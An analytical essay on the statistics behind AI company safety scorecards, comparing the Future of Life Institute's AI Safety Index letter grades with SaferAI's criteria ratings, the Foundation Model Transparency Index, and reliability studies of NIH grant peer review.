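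The best evidence for averaging comes from the Index's own scorecard, published by the Future of Life Institute in July 2026. If we sort each company's six domain letters from best to worst and compare each company with the one ranked just below it, the higher company is never behind in any position, with one exception. Almost the entire ranking would therefore stay the same whatever numbers we assigned to the letters, as long as better letters got higher numbers and the domains counted equally. This check covers only the averaging across domains, because the domain letters already come from averaging the reviewers' grades.

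Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are the exception. Alibaba Cloud has a better letter in governance and at least as good a letter in the other five domains, yet Z.ai has the higher overall score, 0.88 to 0.87. Z.ai must therefore have a higher unpublished score in at least one domain where both companies received the same letter.

The December 2025 ranking was less robust. From highest to lowest, xAI's grades were C, D+, D, D, F and F, and Z.ai's were C-, D+, D, D, D- and F. xAI is ahead only if the step from C- to C is worth more than the step from F to D-. On the grade-point scale, those steps are worth 0.3 and 0.7, which puts Z.ai ahead, but FLI's more precise domain scores put xAI ahead by 0.05. Large gaps in the Index hold up however the letters are converted to numbers, but small ones may not, and reviewer error makes the small ones doubtful anyway.

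Norman conceded that statistics can show whether two sets of numbers differ, but not whether the trait behind them differs by the same amount. For a panel of three to eight, the argument holds only if the gap is too large for the spacing between grades to matter or the reviewers think in grade points. FLI could ask its reviewers whether they do.

### When averages point the wrong way

Torrin Liddell and John Kruschke argued against averaging ordinal ratings in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models: What could possibly go wrong?* (2018). They showed that it can produce a difference where none exists, hide a real one, or reverse the order of two groups. Averaging several items did not reliably solve the problem, which directly challenges Norman's point about totals.

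Reversals can occur when people agree about one thing and disagree about another. Suppose each reviewer has an exact opinion of a company, measured in grade points, which can fall below 0, the value of an F. The reviewer picks the nearest of the five plain letters, so any opinion below 0.5 becomes an F.

| | Average opinion | Standard deviation of opinions | Expected average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
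| Company S | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.63 |
| Company T | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The figures assume that opinions follow a normal distribution. Reviewers think less of company T on average, but T gets the higher average grade because its admirers can raise the average with Bs and Cs, while its harshest critics can't go below an F. This could well matter in the Index, where a third of the July 2026 domain grades were Fs.

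Liddell and Kruschke recommend an ordered-probit model, which assumes that opinions lie on a continuous scale divided into letters by cut-offs. The model uses all the ratings to estimate the cut-offs and each company's average opinion and spread, so the distances between letters don't have to be assumed.

One domain provides only three to eight letter grades for each company, far too few for such a model to estimate an average, a spread and up to 12 cut-offs. If every reviewer gives an F, the grades show that the average opinion is low but not how low. DeepSeek's score of 0 for existential safety in July 2025 implies that this happened.

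FLI would therefore have to analyze all the companies and domains together and assume the same cut-offs for all of them. With nine companies, six domains and five graders per domain, it would have 270 letters. That is enough to roughly estimate the cut-offs between grades that reviewers often give, but not the cut-off between an A and an A+. The estimated average opinions would still be uncertain, but FLI could use the model to calculate how uncertain they are.

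### The middle grade

In *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking* (2007), Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed majority judgment, a method without numbers for elections and for juries, such as those that judge wine. Each judge gives each candidate a grade in words or letters, and the candidate's result is the median grade, or the lower of the two middle grades if the number of judges is even. To break a tie between two candidates, the method removes one median grade from each and compares the new medians, repeating as necessary.

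The result is always a grade that at least one judge gave, so its written description matches that judge's opinion. More than half of the judges gave that grade or a higher one. The method needs the judges to share an understanding of what each grade means, which FLI's descriptions were meant to provide.

The median also limits the influence of extreme grades. If six reviewers give a company a C+ and a seventh gives it an F, the mean falls to 1.97 and FLI would publish a C-, two steps lower. The median stays at C+, so a reviewer who wanted to hurt the company would gain nothing by replacing an honest C with an F. There is no sign that FLI's reviewers exaggerate their grades, but several of them campaign publicly on AI risk, and using the median would make any suspicion of exaggeration less important.

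Critics of majority judgment point out that it can overrule nearly everyone. Suppose that seven reviewers grade two companies as follows.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company P | A | A | A | C | D | D | D | C |
| Company Q | B | B | B | B | F | F | F | B |

Six of the seven reviewers consider P better than Q, but Q has the higher median. Balinski and Laraki would not accept this example as a fair test of the median, because they want judges to assess each candidate's merit rather than compare candidates. FLI also asks its reviewers for absolute grades. Still, a published ranking that put Q first would be hard to defend to those six reviewers.

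Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover raised another objection in *The Majority Judgement voting procedure: a critical evaluation* (2008). A candidate can lose because additional supporters take part. Suppose that three reviewers give P an A, a B and an F, and give Q three Cs. P leads with a median of B to Q's C. Two more reviewers then join, and both prefer P, giving it a D and Q an F. P's median falls to D while Q's stays at C, so Q now leads. This matters for an index whose panel changes with every edition.

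A small panel also makes the median less precise. If opinions follow a normal distribution, the median's standard error is about 16% larger than the mean's with three reviewers and 21% larger with seven, so the median of seven grades is about as precise as the mean of five. If three of seven reviewers give a B and three give an F, the seventh alone determines the median.

FLI would also need a method other than the median to combine the six domains. Anthropic's July 2026 letters have a median of B-, which would not change if its D+ for existential safety became an F. A median is useful for limiting the effect of an unusual reviewer, but across domains it can hide how low a company's weakest grade is, and that grade may be the most important. FLI could take the median of reviewers' grades within each domain and publish the six letters without an overall grade, much as Alaga and colleagues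 recommend for their seven criteria.

### Reviewers with different cut-offs

The methods so far assume that a C means the same from every reviewer. Valen Johnson, then a statistician at Duke University, dropped that assumption in *An Alternative to Traditional GPA for Evaluating Student Performance* (1997). Some Duke instructors gave mostly As and others gave few, so students could raise their averages by choosing lenient courses. Johnson's model estimates a separate set of grade cut-offs for each instructor together with the students' abilities, so an A from a lenient instructor is weaker evidence of ability than an A from a strict one.

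The model can separate leniency from ability because students take courses from several instructors. If the same students do well in one course and badly in another, the instructors' cut-offs probably differ. Duke considered using the method for class rankings, but a faculty council voted it down.

Reviewers' severity mostly cancels out of FLI's rankings, so a model with separate cut-offs for each reviewer would change them mainly where a grade is missing. Suppose a lenient reviewer gives company P a C and company Q a C-, and a strict reviewer gives P a D and skips Q. P averages 1.5 and Q averages 1.7, so Q ranks higher, although the only reviewer who graded both preferred P. The model would adjust for the second reviewer's strictness and could rank P first.

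Johnson's full model needs more data than a panel of three to eight reviewers provides. A reviewer who grades nine companies in four domains gives 36 letters, from which the model must estimate 12 cut-offs. A reviewer who never grades above a B provides no information about where their A would start. FLI could instead assume that all reviewers space their letters in the same way and differ only in severity, which would require only one extra number per reviewer.

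A severity estimate would be most useful for comparing editions. The December 2025 grades show how strict the two departing reviewers were relative to the six who stayed, and the July 2026 grades show how strict the newcomer was relative to the same six. FLI could use these differences to estimate how much of OpenAI's 0.03-point drop came from the change of panel, assuming the six had not become stricter or more lenient themselves. It already has all the grades it needs and could publish the estimate without revealing any individual grade.

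## AI scorecards without panel letters: SaferAI and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Two other groups assess AI companies without asking a panel for letter grades. They split their subject into dozens of narrow items, have their own researchers score each one, and combine the scores with a fixed formula. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates companies' safety frameworks this way. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, housed at Stanford University, counts what companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

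### SaferAI's 65 criteria

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025, revised 2026), Stelling, Murray and colleagues apply SaferAI's method to twelve companies. They adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment (the safeguards) and risk governance. They read only each company's framework, so a company gets no credit for a practice it describes only in a research paper or a model card (the document that reports a model's test results and limits).

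Each criterion gets one of seven scores: 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the matter, 50% if it covers it moderately well but leaves important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. The scores are closer together near 0% and 100% because Stelling and colleagues think it takes more precision to distinguish no mention from a bare mention than to distinguish two middling answers. A firm commitment scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

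One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. Because the reviewers started from a colleague's score and the method section gives no agreement rate, readers can't tell how often the four would have chosen the same number if they had worked separately.

SaferAI combines the scores in nested weighted averages. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a grading sheet for the July 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, reproduces the weights and SaferAI's scores for five companies. Anthropic got 50% for covering the risks known from the literature and 10% for justifying the risks it left out. These two criteria have equal weight, so Anthropic averaged 30% for known risks, which contributed 12 points because known risks make up 40% of the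 dimension. The search for unknown risks makes up 20%, and Anthropic got nothing for it. The remaining 40% is for risk modeling, which means working out how a risk could turn into harm. Anthropic's total for the dimension was 28%, so risk modeling must have added about 16 points.

The four dimensions count equally. In the later paper, Anthropic scores 26% for risk identification, 21% for risk analysis and evaluation, 41% for risk treatment and 49% for governance. The average is 34.25%, which Stelling and colleagues round to 34%. The same calculation reproduces the overall scores of the other eleven companies, from OpenAI's 33% to Cohere's 8%.

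The nesting gives some criteria ten times as much influence as others. With the July 2025 weights, coverage of known risks made up 5% of the overall score, while the expertise of outsiders who look for unknown risks made up 0.5%. Raising a company's coverage score from 50% to 75% would add 1.25 points to its overall score, more than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

### From a percentage to a label

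SaferAI has also summed up its ratings in words. *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024), published in TIME, reported the first round, which was scored from 0 to 5. Anthropic's 2.2 was "moderate", OpenAI and Google DeepMind were "weak", and Meta and Mistral were "very weak". xAI got a 0. A "strong" rating required a score above 4, according to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post introducing the rating system. By July 2025 SaferAI had switched to percentages, and it rated no company better than "weak". Anthropic had the highest score, 35%.

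Stelling and colleagues don't define the labels in their method section, so readers have to infer the cut-offs from the results. In 2024 a company could be rated "moderate" with 2.2 points, or 44% of the maximum. In 2025 the cut-off for the label above "weak" was higher than 35%. A cut-off of 40% would fit both rounds, but SaferAI may well have changed it between them.

Anthropic's fall from "moderate" is weak evidence that its risk management got worse, because SaferAI had also changed which documents it assessed. In the first round it used all public documents, including research papers and reports on individual models. SaferAI then limited itself to frameworks, partly because some companies publish much more than others. As a result, companies with extensive safety research no longer got credit for it.

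SaferAI's researchers see only what a company has written down, but their scale describes a score of 100% as exemplary "implementation", which makes this limit easy to forget. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) repeated the description, explaining that 100% meant a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary fashion.

### One hundred yes-or-no questions

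*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a yes-or-no question about disclosure, such as whether the company reveals how much energy it used to train its flagship model. A company's score is the number of yes answers, with no weighting and no letter grade.

IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's three editions. IBM earned all 34 points for the resources that go into a model, 28 of 30 for the model itself and 33 of 36 for how people use it. No company earned the two points that IBM missed for the model itself. One required a company to disclose how far its training data overlap with the tests of the model's abilities, and the other required it to publish enough code for outsiders to repeat its tests of safeguards.

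Two team members independently scored each indicator for each company, producing 1,300 pairs of scores. They agreed on 89.4% of the pairs, up from about 85% in the two earlier editions. They discussed the other 138 until they reached a consensus.

Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance, since most answers were no. The average score before companies responded was about 31, and two people who each said yes to a random 31% of the indicators would agree 57% of the time. Assuming that level of chance agreement, Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance, is about 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is good agreement, but the scorers still disagreed on 10 or 11 indicators for the average company.

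If another pair of scorers would have settled each disputed indicator as a yes half the time, a company's score would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, and a gap between two companies would have to exceed about 4.5 points to be distinguishable from scorer error. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI (46 to 35) is well above that threshold, but Google's lead over Amazon (41 to 39) is below it. The calculation ignores mistakes that both scorers made. Nobody outside FLI can do even this much for the AI Safety Index without guessing how much its reviewers' grades differed.

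The companies' replies probably changed the scores more than the scorers' disagreements did. Wan and colleagues sent each company its scores with the reasons for them and allowed one week for a first response. Long email exchanges and meetings often followed. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points and finished with 66. Before publication, the team sent each company its final report to validate.

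This procedure catches errors, but it also rewards companies for taking part. Seven companies wrote their own transparency reports and averaged 54 points. The team wrote the reports for the other six, which averaged 25. Wan and colleagues give two explanations: a company can disclose facts no outsider could find, and secretive companies are less likely to write a report. When they looked at six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as a change log, companies that wrote reports still scored higher, 4.6 points to 3.5, so the second explanation probably accounts for part of the gap.

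### Judgment before the arithmetic

Adding up a company's points takes no judgment, but the earlier steps do, starting with choosing the indicators. For the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators, changed 36 and kept nine. The average score fell from 58 to 40.69, and they conclude that transparency has declined. They have some direct evidence, such as OpenAI no longer naming its computing provider. But they also made several indicators stricter on purpose, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how much transparency has declined.

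How much a company must disclose to earn a point matters just as much. In earlier editions, a company earned a point for clearly describing several things its model could do. Now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for in the last stages of development. OpenAI got the point for its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic also has a bug bounty but missed the point because its disclosure left out key terms.

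If a company says it lacks some information and names the party that holds it, the scorers usually award the point. This probably explains why Writer, which sells AI to businesses, got full marks for usage data even though Wan and colleagues write that no company gives detailed statistics on the amount of usage.

SaferAI's seven levels allow partial credit, which a yes-or-no score does not, but they also create more boundaries for reviewers to disagree about. Stelling and colleagues concede that reasonable people could disagree about whether a framework addresses a criterion "partially" (25%) or "moderately" (50%). A weighted average also treats the step from 25% to 50% as equal to the step from 50% to 75%, much as a grade average treats the steps between letters as equal.

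The criteria can shift too. Stelling and colleagues say they keep the method fixed so that readers can track progress. But in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the July sheet with SaferAI's scores, one criterion is whether a company has defined its risk tolerance (the most risk it will accept) for "most" risks. The later paper changes "most" to "all". xAI scored 57% for setting a risk tolerance in July, while every company scores below 25% in the paper. The new wording may not be the main cause, because xAI had meanwhile replaced its draft framework with a final version that removed some specific thresholds.

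Scorers can also have a stake in the result. SaferAI helped G42, an Abu Dhabi company, write its framework, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and readers can look up the reasons for each of G42's scores.

### What a reader can check

The best argument for scoring item by item is that companies can challenge the reasons for each score. Stelling and colleagues publish a score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and suggested improvements for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, more than 100,000 words in total. A company that objects to its 34% can point to a sentence it thinks SaferAI misread. If it objects to a C+ from FLI, it can dispute the evidence in the grading sheet, but not the reasons behind a particular reviewer's letter.

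Item scores also allow comparisons that a panel's average can't. SaferAI took the best score any company achieved on each criterion and combined these into a "peer ceiling" of 51%. A company could score nearly three times the median of 18% just by copying commitments its competitors have already made.

Even small errors are easy to find. Stelling and colleagues write that OpenAI scored 63% and Google DeepMind 43% on the criterion for covering known risks, but neither number is on the seven-level scale. The first is the rounded average of 75% and 50%, and the second of 75% and 10%, so each is probably the combined score for two criteria. Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 46 and Meta 31 in most places, but 43 and 28 in one. Only the higher numbers fit the published average of 40.69.

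### Equal points for unequal matters

The Transparency Index gives a company one point for publishing a change log, which all 13 companies do, and one point for naming the outsiders who tested its model before release. Few people would consider these equally important. A topic also carries more weight when the team divides it into more items. How a company acquired its training data is worth up to 12 points, while internal oversight, whistleblower protection and commitments to governments are worth three points in total.

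Changing the indicators' weights could reorder some pairs of companies more easily than others. Anthropic earned 13 points that OpenAI missed, and OpenAI earned two that Anthropic missed, so OpenAI could overtake Anthropic only if those two indicators counted for more than the other 13 combined. Google earned ten points that Amazon missed, and Amazon earned eight that Google missed, so a modest change in the weights could put Amazon ahead.

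SaferAI weights its four dimensions equally, and that choice determines which company ranks first. If the governance dimension were left out, OpenAI would average 33% and Anthropic 29%. Readers can't test FLI's domain grades this way because each reviewer weighs the indicators privately.

Averaging items can also hide differences between companies, just as averaging reviewers can. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), another July sheet with SaferAI's scores, gives OpenAI 90% for having a board committee that oversees risk and 0% for oversight by bodies outside the board. Anthropic gets 25% and 75% on the same items. The two arrangements are very different, but their averages are 45% and 50%.

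A more serious objection is that both systems reward companies more for what they say than for how well they do it. The Transparency Index does this deliberately because it measures disclosure, so IBM's 95 is not a safety score. SaferAI's ratings are easier to misread. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well for defining danger thresholds while setting them too high to be useful, or for hiring auditors who lack expertise. The ratings also can't penalize a company for breaking its commitments. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card.

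An expert panel can in principle take such things into account. FLI's reviewers may give a detailed framework a low grade if they consider its thresholds useless.

### The same frameworks before a panel

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) uses SaferAI's four dimensions as the four indicators in its safety-frameworks domain, so the two can be compared directly. FLI organizes the evidence under these indicators and leaves the grading to its own reviewers. SaferAI published its 2025 ratings on July 17, the same date that appears on FLI's summer 2025 report. SaferAI's later scores date from around the time of FLI's December 2025 edition. They predate the new framework that Anthropic released in February 2026, so they can't be compared with FLI's July 2026 grades for Anthropic.

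| Company | SaferAI, July 2025 | FLI, July 2025 | SaferAI, later paper | FLI, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 2.15, C | 34% | 2.65, C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.00, C | 33% | 2.55, C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 1.50, D+ | 20% | 2.45, C+ |
| Meta | 22% | 1.50, D+ | 21% | 1.62, D+ |
| xAI | 18% | 1.50, D+ | 16% | 1.50, D+ |

The level of a SaferAI score can't be compared with the level of a letter grade. SaferAI measures companies against industries with decades of practice and calls its own benchmark aspirational, so a 34% doesn't mean what it would at most American schools, where it would fail and a C+ would pass. The order of the companies and the relative gaps between them are more informative.

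In July, SaferAI's scores and FLI's grades both put Anthropic slightly ahead of OpenAI and the other three companies well behind. But FLI had included SaferAI's scores in the grading sheets, where its reviewers could see them before choosing their letters, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

For December, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes the companies' thresholds in prose. The panel and SaferAI still ranked the companies in almost the same order, with only Google DeepMind and Meta swapped. But the panel put Google DeepMind 83% of the way from xAI up to Anthropic, compared with only 22% in SaferAI's ratings. Reviewer error is unlikely to explain the swap. Google DeepMind was 0.83 points ahead of Meta in FLI's grades. With six graders, a reviewer spread of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.5 between a reviewer's errors for the two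 companies, a gap of 0.40 would have passed the 95% test.

Stelling and colleagues noticed that their ranking of these two companies differs from FLI's. They attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments, whereas FLI also considers things like safety research. That explanation fits FLI's overall grades, but it fits less well for FLI's grades in a domain built on the same four dimensions.

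More convincing is SaferAI's other explanation, that it marked Google DeepMind down for discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary" and credited Meta for spelling out how its models could lead to catastrophe. FLI's reviewers may have minded vague wording less, or given more weight to safeguards. The five companies rank in the same order on SaferAI's risk treatment scores alone as they did with FLI's panel, with scores including 41% for Anthropic, 27% for Google DeepMind, 20% for Meta and 5% for xAI. Some reviewers may also have read vague passages more favorably because they knew the company's research.

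The Transparency Index overlaps less with FLI's Index, but its scores can be compared with FLI's December grades for Information Sharing. Anthropic leads the companies that appear in both. Meta is last in FLI's domain, far behind xAI, but scores 31 points in the Transparency Index to xAI's 14. The two domains cover different things, since FLI includes lobbying and Wan and colleagues ask a great deal about data and computing power. But each company did better with the group it had answered. xAI answered FLI's survey and did not write a report for the Transparency Index, while Meta did the opposite.

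## Grant review at the US National Institutes of Health

FLI does not publish how much its reviewers disagree, so any estimate of the error in its grades has to assume an amount of disagreement. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, also averages scores from experts, and researchers have repeatedly measured how much scores differ when different experts review the same grant proposal.

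### How NIH scores an application

At least three members of a review panel read an application closely, write critiques and give it a preliminary score for its likely impact. Scores are whole numbers from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The panel normally discusses only the better-scoring half of its applications. Every member, including those who wrote no critique, then privately gives each discussed application a final score.

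The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH, explains the arithmetic in its *Grant stage indicator*. NIH rounds the reviewers' average score to one decimal place and multiplies it by ten, so an average of 1.34 becomes 1.3 and then 13. Some applications also get a percentile, including those for an R01, NIH's standard grant for a research project.

NIH used to report finer distinctions. Reviewers could choose any of 41 scores from 1.0 to 5.0, and the published averages ran from 100 to 500. The Committee on Rating of Grant Applications (1996), which NIH set up to examine the ratings, complained that staff had to defend funding decisions based on "small and likely meaningless mathematical differences". It recommended a scale of eight steps, or eleven at most, and scores with two digits. The current system, described in NIH's *Criterion Scoring* (2008), is close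 to that advice and allows 81 possible results, from 10 to 90.

If FLI also reported only two digits, Anthropic's 2.66 would become 2.7, the value of a B-, and OpenAI's 2.28 would become 2.3, the value of a C+. Both companies narrowly missed these grades.

### What the scores decide in 2026

Until recently, a tiny difference in score could decide whether a project was funded. About half of NIH's institutes used a payline, or cutoff score, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biology societies. NIH (2025) then announced a common funding strategy for all its institutes, which took effect in January 2026 and does not allow paylines (NIH, 2026). Institute directors now weigh the reviews together with factors such as career stage, geographic balance and available funds. NIH concedes that applicants may find it harder to judge their chances from a score.

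Jon Lorsch, NIH's deputy director for extramural research, argues in NIH webinar materials (2026) that the change makes peer review more important. That may be true of the written critiques, but the numerical score clearly has less influence on funding decisions than it did.

NIH may soon stop showing final scores to applicants and to the officials who choose among applications. *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (NIH, 2026) proposes that panels still score applications, but that NIH sort them into three categories: "most competitive" for the top 25% of scores, "competitive" for the next 25%, and "not discussed" for the rest. One stated reason is that scores are "estimates with imperfect discriminative ability". NIH took comments until October 13, 2026.

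Broad categories suit an imprecise score, but they have the same weakness as FLI's letters. An application just inside the top 25% would get a better label than one just outside it, and officials couldn't see how close the two were. FLI at least prints the overall score next to the letter.

With more than 35,000 applications under review for a single funding round, NIH shortened its summaries of panel discussions. Under its *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), each summary now includes a sentence on how much consensus there was in the vote, which FLI does not report. The notice also reduces the share of applications that most panels discuss to 30–35%. The middle third are labeled "competitive but not discussed" and can still receive funding.

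### Different reviewers, the same applications

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated NIH's review process to see whether reviewers would agree. They used 25 real R01 applications, all of which NIH had funded, some only after a revision. The reviewers produced 83 ratings, about three per application.

Researchers usually measure this kind of agreement as reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the applications. Reliability is 1 if all reviewers of an application always give it the same score, and 0 if two scores for the same application are no more alike than scores for two different ones. The estimate in this experiment was 0, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. Pier and colleagues concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an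 application than on the research it proposed.

In a University of Wisconsin–Madison press release, Pier said that each reviewer was consistent, but that reviewers differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score. The AI companies' reviewers who split evenly between F and D- over unwritten safety frameworks in December 2024 probably disagreed in the same way.

Panel discussion brought reviewers closer to their own colleagues, but different panels still didn't agree with each other. Carnes and Pier (2017) reported this in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, a set of slides on earlier work by the same team. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.08 for individual reviewers before discussion, 0.67 within panels afterwards, and -0.05 between panels.

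This is a reason not to judge the Index by its reviewer spread alone. If reviewers discuss their grades before settling them, the spread will shrink, and so will the standard error calculated from it, but a second panel might still reach quite different grades.

### Why agreement can be zero

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, objected to how others had used the result. Some had cited it as proof that peer review is completely arbitrary, although Pier's team had said it might not apply to all applications. If τ² is the variance between applications and σ² the variance between reviewers of the same application, the reliability of an average of *n* reviewers is

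τ² / (τ² + σ²/*n*)

Funded applications are all good, so a study that includes only them has a small τ², the variance in quality between applications. Reliability then falls toward zero even if reviewers are just as careful.

Erosheva and colleagues analyzed preliminary scores for 2,076 applications that NIH received between 2014 and 2016, covering the full range of quality. Reliability was 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for an average of three, which they consider good. When they kept only the best two thirds of the applications, the reliability estimate dropped to exactly zero. They also showed that with two or three reviewers per application, the usual methods can estimate reliability as zero even when it is higher.

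So reviewers can separate strong applications from weak ones, but they have great trouble ranking the strong ones. This makes their reviews less useful to funders, which often have to choose among strong applications.

A larger experiment also found low agreement. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) analyzed reviews of 48 real R01 proposals by 412 scientists. Each scientist reviewed three proposals, and each proposal had about 26 reviewers. NIH had eventually funded every project, but for half of them the reviewers saw an earlier version that NIH had rejected. The range of quality was therefore wider than in Pier's experiment, though still narrower than among all applications. Reliability was about 0.2 with three reviewers, and reaching 0.5 would take 12.

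By far the largest part of the variation came from how particular reviewers scored particular proposals, rather than from differences between the proposals or in reviewers' overall strictness. If the same were true of the Index, the correlation ρ between a reviewer's errors on two companies would be below 0.5. If ρ were 0.2, the standard error of the gap between two companies would be about 26% larger than with the value of 0.5 used for most of the December 2025 estimates. FLI's reviewers may differ more in overall strictness than grant reviewers do, but there is no evidence that they do.

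Forscher and colleagues also compared the language of the critiques by counting words in nine categories, such as praise and negation. Each proposal would need at least 86 reviewers for these counts to reach a reliability of 0.5. They acknowledge that counting words is a crude way to compare critiques, but the result still casts some doubt on NIH's plan to shift attention from scores to comments.

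Choosing reviewers differently may not help much either. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to test whether factors such as reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other were related to disagreement. Several were, but most of the effects were small.

### How many reviewers a precise score needs

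In February 2008 a working group advised NIH to have at least four reviewers per application. Kaplan, Lacetera and Kaplan (2008), in *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review*, checked what four could achieve. An average of *n* independent scores with a standard deviation of *s* has a 95% margin of error *e* of 1.96*s*/√*n*. Solving for *n* gives the number of reviewers that a chosen margin requires:

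*n* = (1.96*s* / *e*)²

If reviewers' scores have a standard deviation of 1 on the old five-point scale, the average of four scores has a margin of error of about one point. Reducing that margin to 0.1 takes 384 reviewers. NIH was then reporting averages to the nearest 0.01, and a margin that small would take almost 40,000 reviewers.

The weak point is the standard deviation, which Kaplan and colleagues took from an experiment in which undergraduates scored ideas for short movies, because no suitable data on grant reviewers existed. Experts could agree more than the undergraduates did. The data from Erosheva and colleagues allow a rough check, because they also include 72 proposals that experts scored from 1 to 5 for the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Among the best 55 of these, the variance between reviewers of the same proposal was 0.386, which is a standard deviation of 0.62.

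FLI's scale is nearly the same length, from 0 to 4.3, so a reviewer spread of 0.6 is a reasonable illustration. FLI would need (1.96 × 0.6 / 0.15)² reviewers, or about 61, to get a domain score to within half a letter step (0.15 points). It would need about 13,800 to justify the second decimal, with a margin of 0.01. The next table shows how much the number of reviewers needed depends on the spread.

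| Margin of error for one domain score | Spread 0.3 | Spread 0.6 | Spread 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (one step) | 4 | 15 | 35 |
| 0.15 (half a step) | 15 | 61 | 138 |
| 0.05 | 138 | 553 | 1,245 |
| 0.01 | 3,457 | 13,830 | 31,117 |

With six reviewers and a spread of 0.6, the margin of error is 0.48, about a step and a half. Halving it would take four times as many reviewers.

The overall score needs fewer reviewers per domain than a single domain's score does, because it averages six domains. If errors in different domains are unrelated, about 10 reviewers per domain would estimate it to within half a step, and about 2,300 to within 0.01. Reviewers who are strict in every domain would increase the number needed.

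There probably aren't 13,800 people in the world who are qualified to grade AI companies' safety practices, but the formula assumes an unlimited pool. If only 500 people were qualified, after correcting for the small pool, a margin of 0.15 would require 55 of them and a margin of 0.01 would still require 483.

The second decimal is still useful for checking FLI's arithmetic, but no realistic panel could show that OpenAI's score of 2.28 is really below 2.3, as its grade of C implies.

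The formula also applies to one score at a time. It gives the right number of reviewers for measuring the gap between two companies if ρ, the correlation between a reviewer's errors for the two, is 0.5. If those errors are unrelated, FLI would need twice as many reviewers for the same margin.

Kaplan and colleagues illustrated the effect on rankings with five of the movie ideas, whose final averages ranged from 3.46 to 3.64. They added reviewers one at a time, in random order, up to 40. Some ideas ranked well with fewer than ten reviewers and badly with more than 30, and one that started near the bottom settled in first place only after 25 reviewers. That 0.18-point range is almost the same as the 0.19-point gap between xAI and Alibaba Cloud in December 2025. The companies' scores are steadier because each combines six domains, but FLI had only eight reviewers.

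### Adjusting for the reviewers

Valen Johnson, whose model for Duke University's grades allowed for strict and lenient instructors, later applied the same idea to grants. In *Statistical analysis of the National Institutes of Health peer review system* (2008), he modeled how reviewers differ in their use of the rating scale and applied the model to actual R01 ratings. Gawrylewski's news report on the work, *Tackling peer review bias*, put the number of reviewers at about 14,000. Adjusting the ratings would have changed 25% of the pool of funded proposals.

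Gawrylewski describes this as bias in the reviews of as many as 25% of all proposals, which is a different claim. If NIH funds 20 of every 100 proposals, replacing a quarter of those 20 means that five lose funding and five others gain it, so the outcome changes for ten of the 100.

Johnson showed that many funding decisions depended on NIH's choice, made without much notice, to take every reviewer's score at face value. The result doesn't prove that the adjusted list would produce better science. Checking that would require an independent measure of a proposal's quality, and Erosheva and colleagues point out that no accepted one exists.

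FLI makes the same choice, but its reviewers' severity mostly cancels out of its rankings. Severity often doesn't cancel out at NIH, because competing applications can have different reviewers.

The 1996 committee had favored a simpler correction, which was to give every reviewer's scores the same average and standard deviation before combining them. NIH still averages the raw scores. In the Index, standardizing would keep differences in reviewers' severity from affecting the ranking, but the letters would no longer show how good the panel thought the companies were overall, because a panel that considered all nine reckless would give them the same average as a panel that admired them.

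### Grants and AI companies

AI companies differ from each other much more than funded grant proposals do, which should make FLI's panel look far more reliable than Pier's. The December 2025 overall scores support this, with a variance of 0.46 across all eight companies. With four reviewers per domain, a spread of 0.6 and a ρ of 0.5, reviewer error would contribute less than 0.01 of that 0.46, giving a reliability of about 0.98. Even if reviewers repeated their errors in every domain, reliability would be about 0.90.

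The variance among the five lower companies is only 0.006. If the errors in different domains are unrelated, reviewer error alone would produce slightly more than that, so the estimated reliability is zero, as it was for Pier's 25 funded applications.

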